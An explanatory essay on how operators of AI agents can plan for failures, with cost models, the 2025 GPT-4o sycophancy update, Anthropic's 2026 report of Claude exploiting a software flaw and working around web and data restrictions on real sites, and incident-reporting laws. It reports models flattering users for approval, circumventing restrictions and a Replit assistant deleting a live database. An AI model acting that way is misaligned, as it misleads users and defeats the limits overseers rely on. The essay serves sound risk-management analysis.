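How a company should plan for an AI agent's failures depends on what it can predict about them. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. If the shop knows that the agent miscalculates refunds in foreign currencies, it can send those requests to a person. If it knows only that the agent gets about one refund in 50 wrong, it can't tell which ones are wrong, but it can set money aside to cover them. If the agent might do something nobody at the shop has imagined, the shop needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting the failure, such as a cap on refund size.

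### Matching remedies to what the operator can foresee

| What the operator can foresee | Suitable remedies | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases will fail | Exclude those cases or hand them to a person | On those cases only |
| How often the system fails, but not when | Budget for failures, insure against them or check every result | Thinly, on every case |
| Neither the kind of failure nor its rate | Limited permissions, reversible actions, gradual release, monitoring and incident reporting | On every case, including those the system would get right |

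An insurer needs to forecast only the failure rate and the size of the losses. If a shop's AI agent issues 10,000 refunds a month, gets one in 50 wrong and loses £40 on each error, the shop can expect to lose about £8,000 a month. An insurer could cover those losses for a premium. But insurers rely on losses being mostly independent, and copies of the same model have the same faults. An insurer that covered 1,000 shops using the same agent could face claims from all of them in the week after a bad update.

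Limited permissions reduce the harm from a failure whatever its cause. If the payment system rejects any refund above £50, the agent can't pay out £5,000, whether it has made a mistake or a customer has tricked it. The cap has to be in the payment system, because an agent that misreads its other instructions may also misread an instruction about the cap. Pan and colleagues advise operators to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but to restrict its authority as if it were untrusted software. They want independent checks that the agent cannot waive.

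The same limits have to apply to any other agents it passes work to. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more breaches of authorisation, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. An operator who looked only at the completion rate would have thought the longer chains were better.

If an action is reversible, the operator can undo a mistake. When Replit's assistant deleted a live database, the harm depended on whether anyone could restore the data. A shop can restore a database from a backup, but it can't unsend an email or reliably recover money from a stranger. Requiring a person's confirmation therefore makes more sense for emails and payments than for actions that can be undone.

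Gradual release limits how many people a failure reaches before the operator can respond. Suppose a new version of an assistant misleads one customer in 10,000, and the service handles ten million conversations a day. Staff notice the problem after ten complaints and need two more days to withdraw the version. If every misled customer complains, a full release misleads about 2,010 people, nearly all of them while staff are withdrawing it. A release to 1% of customers misleads about 30, even though staff take a day to notice the problem instead of a quarter of an hour.

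Monitoring and incident reporting can make a previously unforeseen failure foreseeable. Once the shop knows which kinds of refunds go wrong, it may be able to replace a limit on every refund with an exclusion for those few kinds.

### When a less accurate system is the better choice

Suppose an operator is choosing between two systems to handle 100 tasks. System A fails on ten tasks that the operator can recognise beforehand, and System B fails on five without warning. Handing a task to a person costs 1, and an unnoticed failure costs c. For simplicity, the systems cost nothing to run and the person makes no mistakes.

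With System A, the operator can hand over the ten tasks at a cost of 10 or let them fail at a cost of 10c, so A costs the smaller of 10 and 10c. With System B, the operator can accept five failures at a cost of 5c or hand over everything at a cost of 100, so B costs the smaller of 5c and 100.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure (c) | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
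| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 or more | 10 | 100 |

B is better only when c is below 2, meaning that an unnoticed failure costs less than twice as much as having a person do the task. When c is above 20, the operator would do better to use no AI at all than to rely on B, while A can still do 90 of the tasks. (With an error limit of 1%, A's predictably valid region is 90% and B's is zero.)

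*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance. Rabanser and colleagues likewise prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that "fails rarely but unpredictably". The comparison supports this preference when mistakes are expensive, but the result also depends on how rare the unpredictable failures are. If B failed on only one task in 1,000, it would cost 0.1c per 100 tasks and be cheaper than A until c reached 100.

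The comparison also assumes that the operator recognises all ten tasks that A would fail and hands over only those. If the operator recognises r of the ten and also hands over f tasks that A would have done correctly, A costs r + f + (10 − r)c. The operator can still hand over everything at a cost of 100. The table shows the results when f is nine, a tenth of the tasks that A can do.

| Failures recognised | False alarms | Cost of A when the operator acts on the warnings | Values of c for which A is cheaper than B |
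|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Above 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | Above 3.8 |
| 8 | 9 | 17 + 2c | Between 5.7 and 41.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 15 + 4c | Between 15 and 21.25 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 + 5c | None |

An operator who recognises only five of A's failures misses the other five, which is as many as B has, and also pays for the handovers. If the operator recognises six, A is cheaper over a narrow range of failure costs and saves at most 5. Where the range has an upper limit, failures above it are so expensive that the operator would hand over everything with either system.

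With current predictors, A's advantage would often be much smaller than in the ideal case. Suppose a predictor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator chooses the cut-off that favours A most. If the predictor did as well as Zhou and colleagues' rating-based ones, A would become the better choice when c passed about 11 on familiar tasks (an AUROC of 0.84) or about 16 on new benchmarks (0.75). On the new benchmarks, the operator would by then be handing over more than half the tasks.

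B can also be the better choice if its results are easy to check. Suppose a check costs k per task and catches every failure before it does harm. Checking all of B's work and redoing the five failures costs 100k + 5, which is less than A's 10 if k is below 0.05, a twentieth of the cost of doing the task. B is then cheaper than A however expensive an unnoticed failure would be. Automated tests may be cheap enough for some software, but a lawyer may need nearly as long to check a contract as to write one.

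Predictability deserves priority over reliability when failures would do serious harm, the operator can foresee most of them, and finished work is hard to check. If any of these conditions is missing, a lower failure rate may matter more.

Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and asks for human review. A buyer also needs to know how often this happens, because a system that handed every task to a human would save the operator nothing.

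### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI had gathered several kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality, generally looked good.
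- Safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their responses with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some thought it felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

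OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases tracked it. A test for sycophancy could have helped OpenAI forecast this failure.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this update. One training change had rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and OpenAI lists thumbs-up ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests. A model that had learned to flatter users for approval would therefore tend to do well on the test. OpenAI believes that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

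OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' unease. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

The criticism is easier to make in hindsight. To know how much weight the testers' unease deserved, we would need to know how often they felt the same about updates that turned out well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is bad rises from 10% to 25%. The update is still probably fine, but delaying it for more testing is worthwhile if releasing a bad update does more than three times as much harm as delaying a good one.

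OpenAI limited the damage by reversing the release. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could expose many people. Restoring the old model couldn't undo anything users had already done on the new one's advice.

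OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block releases over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let interested users try some releases early and give direct feedback.

The sycophancy tests help OpenAI predict one known kind of failure. Early trials and testers' judgement might catch other kinds, but they aren't guaranteed to. After its release that November, GPT-5.1 still tended to mention goblins and use its web browser as a calculator.

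### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic faced a different problem in October 2026, because its model had affected outside organisations during tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and web access. US federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and it notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

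*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic then suspended live web access in its internal evaluations. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026), the disclosure also prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

The suspension limits permissions, so it doesn't require Anthropic to predict what Claude will do next. In an evaluation with no connection to the live web, Claude can't submit a form on a real website, whatever its reason for trying. A narrower rule, such as a ban on submitting sensitive forms, would have covered only one of the actions Anthropic had already seen.

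This protection makes the tests less like real use. An agent on the live web meets broken pages, unclear rules and unexpected obstacles, and a test without them may predict its behavior there poorly. A simulated web could restore some of the realism, but in OpenAI's deployment simulation, differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest forecasting errors.

The suspension also applies only to evaluations, but some of the unintended actions happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for other work, so those uses need their own limits.

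It is also debatable how surprising the October cases were. Anthropic had already reported more serious cybersecurity incidents in July and September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) explains that the models in those earlier incidents were running without their usual cyber safeguards for a test, and that in one case an outside company's test environment allowed internet access by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute had separately reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. After these reports, a developer could reasonably have expected more unwanted actions online without knowing what form they would take. That expectation is enough to justify limiting access, but it is too general to produce a list of forbidden actions.

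Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have released some models to selected partners first, slowed other releases, and paused some training. As with OpenAI's A/B test in 2025, an early release helps only if someone looks for the right signs of trouble. Partners may also use a model differently from the public, so they could miss failures that ordinary requests would reveal.

### What current rules ask for

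Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed or adopted several requirements for advanced AI. They differ in whether they require evidence of reliability, a forecast or a response to surprises.

| Requirement or practice | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|
| Advice from Rabanser and colleagues | Evidence of reliability, with some forecasting |
| Microsoft's draft code of conduct | A model that people can stop when it surprises them |
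| Incident reporting under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A response to surprise |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Independent scrutiny, which could cover all three |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a restricted trial to real work, much as an aircraft must meet certification requirements before it enters service. A customer-service agent might also need a minimum score for predictability, which requires a forecast. They also recommend incident reports and reviews after failures to address problems that the minimum scores miss.

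An operator can work out from its own costs how low an agent's failure rate must be before letting it work without review is worthwhile. If handing over a task costs 1 and an unnoticed failure costs c, the rate must be below 1/c. When a failure costs 20 times as much as a handover, the agent must fail less than 5% of the time. When it costs 1,000 times as much, the limit is 0.1%, and the operator would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support the claim that the agent meets it.

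Rabanser and colleagues also want stricter requirements for agents that act with more autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Suppose such an agent does 100 tasks, a person would cost 1 per task, and each unnoticed failure costs 20. Without review, the agent's ten failures cost 200, twice as much as having a person do everything. If review costs 0.1 per task and catches nine of the ten failures, and a person redoes those nine tasks, the total falls to 39: 10 for review, 9 for the repeated work and 20 for the missed failure. The agent is then well worth using, provided the reviewer does catch most of its mistakes.

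Thresholds can also do harm if people treat them as sufficient. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that a company could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. They want reliability tests to supplement human oversight and monitoring.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct deals more directly with surprise. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document about keeping people in control of very advanced AI. Microsoft intends to use it to guide its model development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

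A working shutdown procedure is useful even when nobody knows why a model is misbehaving. The rule about failing tasks could also lower the cost of failures. If a model stops at a restriction and reports that it can't continue, the operator can hand the task to a person at a cost of 1. If the model gets around the restriction without telling anyone, the operator may incur c, the cost of an unnoticed failure. Claude sometimes got around restrictions in this way on real websites.

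But a written rule is not evidence that a model will follow it, and Microsoft published the draft before using it in training. To rely on the rule, an operator would need to know how often a trained model stops, including when it has an easy way around the restriction. That has to be tested, like any other claim about reliability.

The state laws concentrate on severe risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law will give them 72 hours from January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Writing one involves some forecasting, because a developer has to consider what a model might do before planning precautions. But neither law sets a minimum success rate for ordinary tasks or requires a developer to publish a numerical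 forecast and compare it with the result.

An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, so it mostly protects people from the next failure. SB 53, as California passed it in 2025, also defines incidents narrowly. It covers events such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's low-impact actions on websites would probably not qualify, although both were useful warnings to their developers.

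To calculate a failure rate from incident reports, a regulator also needs to know how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues recommend pairing each incident report with a measure of exposure, such as hours of work or the number of tool calls an agent made.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI developer and can see information it doesn't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

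These arrangements provide access but do not require a particular kind of evidence. An evaluator could check a developer's reliability figures, record a forecast before a release or investigate an incident afterwards. Before a release like GPT-4o's, an outsider with enough access could record that the tests looked good but some testers were uneasy, so that others could later judge whether the tests or the testers had been the better guide. Evaluators could also record numbers from deployment simulation and forecasts of rare failures. If OpenAI delayed a forecast until after a release, the forecast could no longer help anyone decide whether to release the model.
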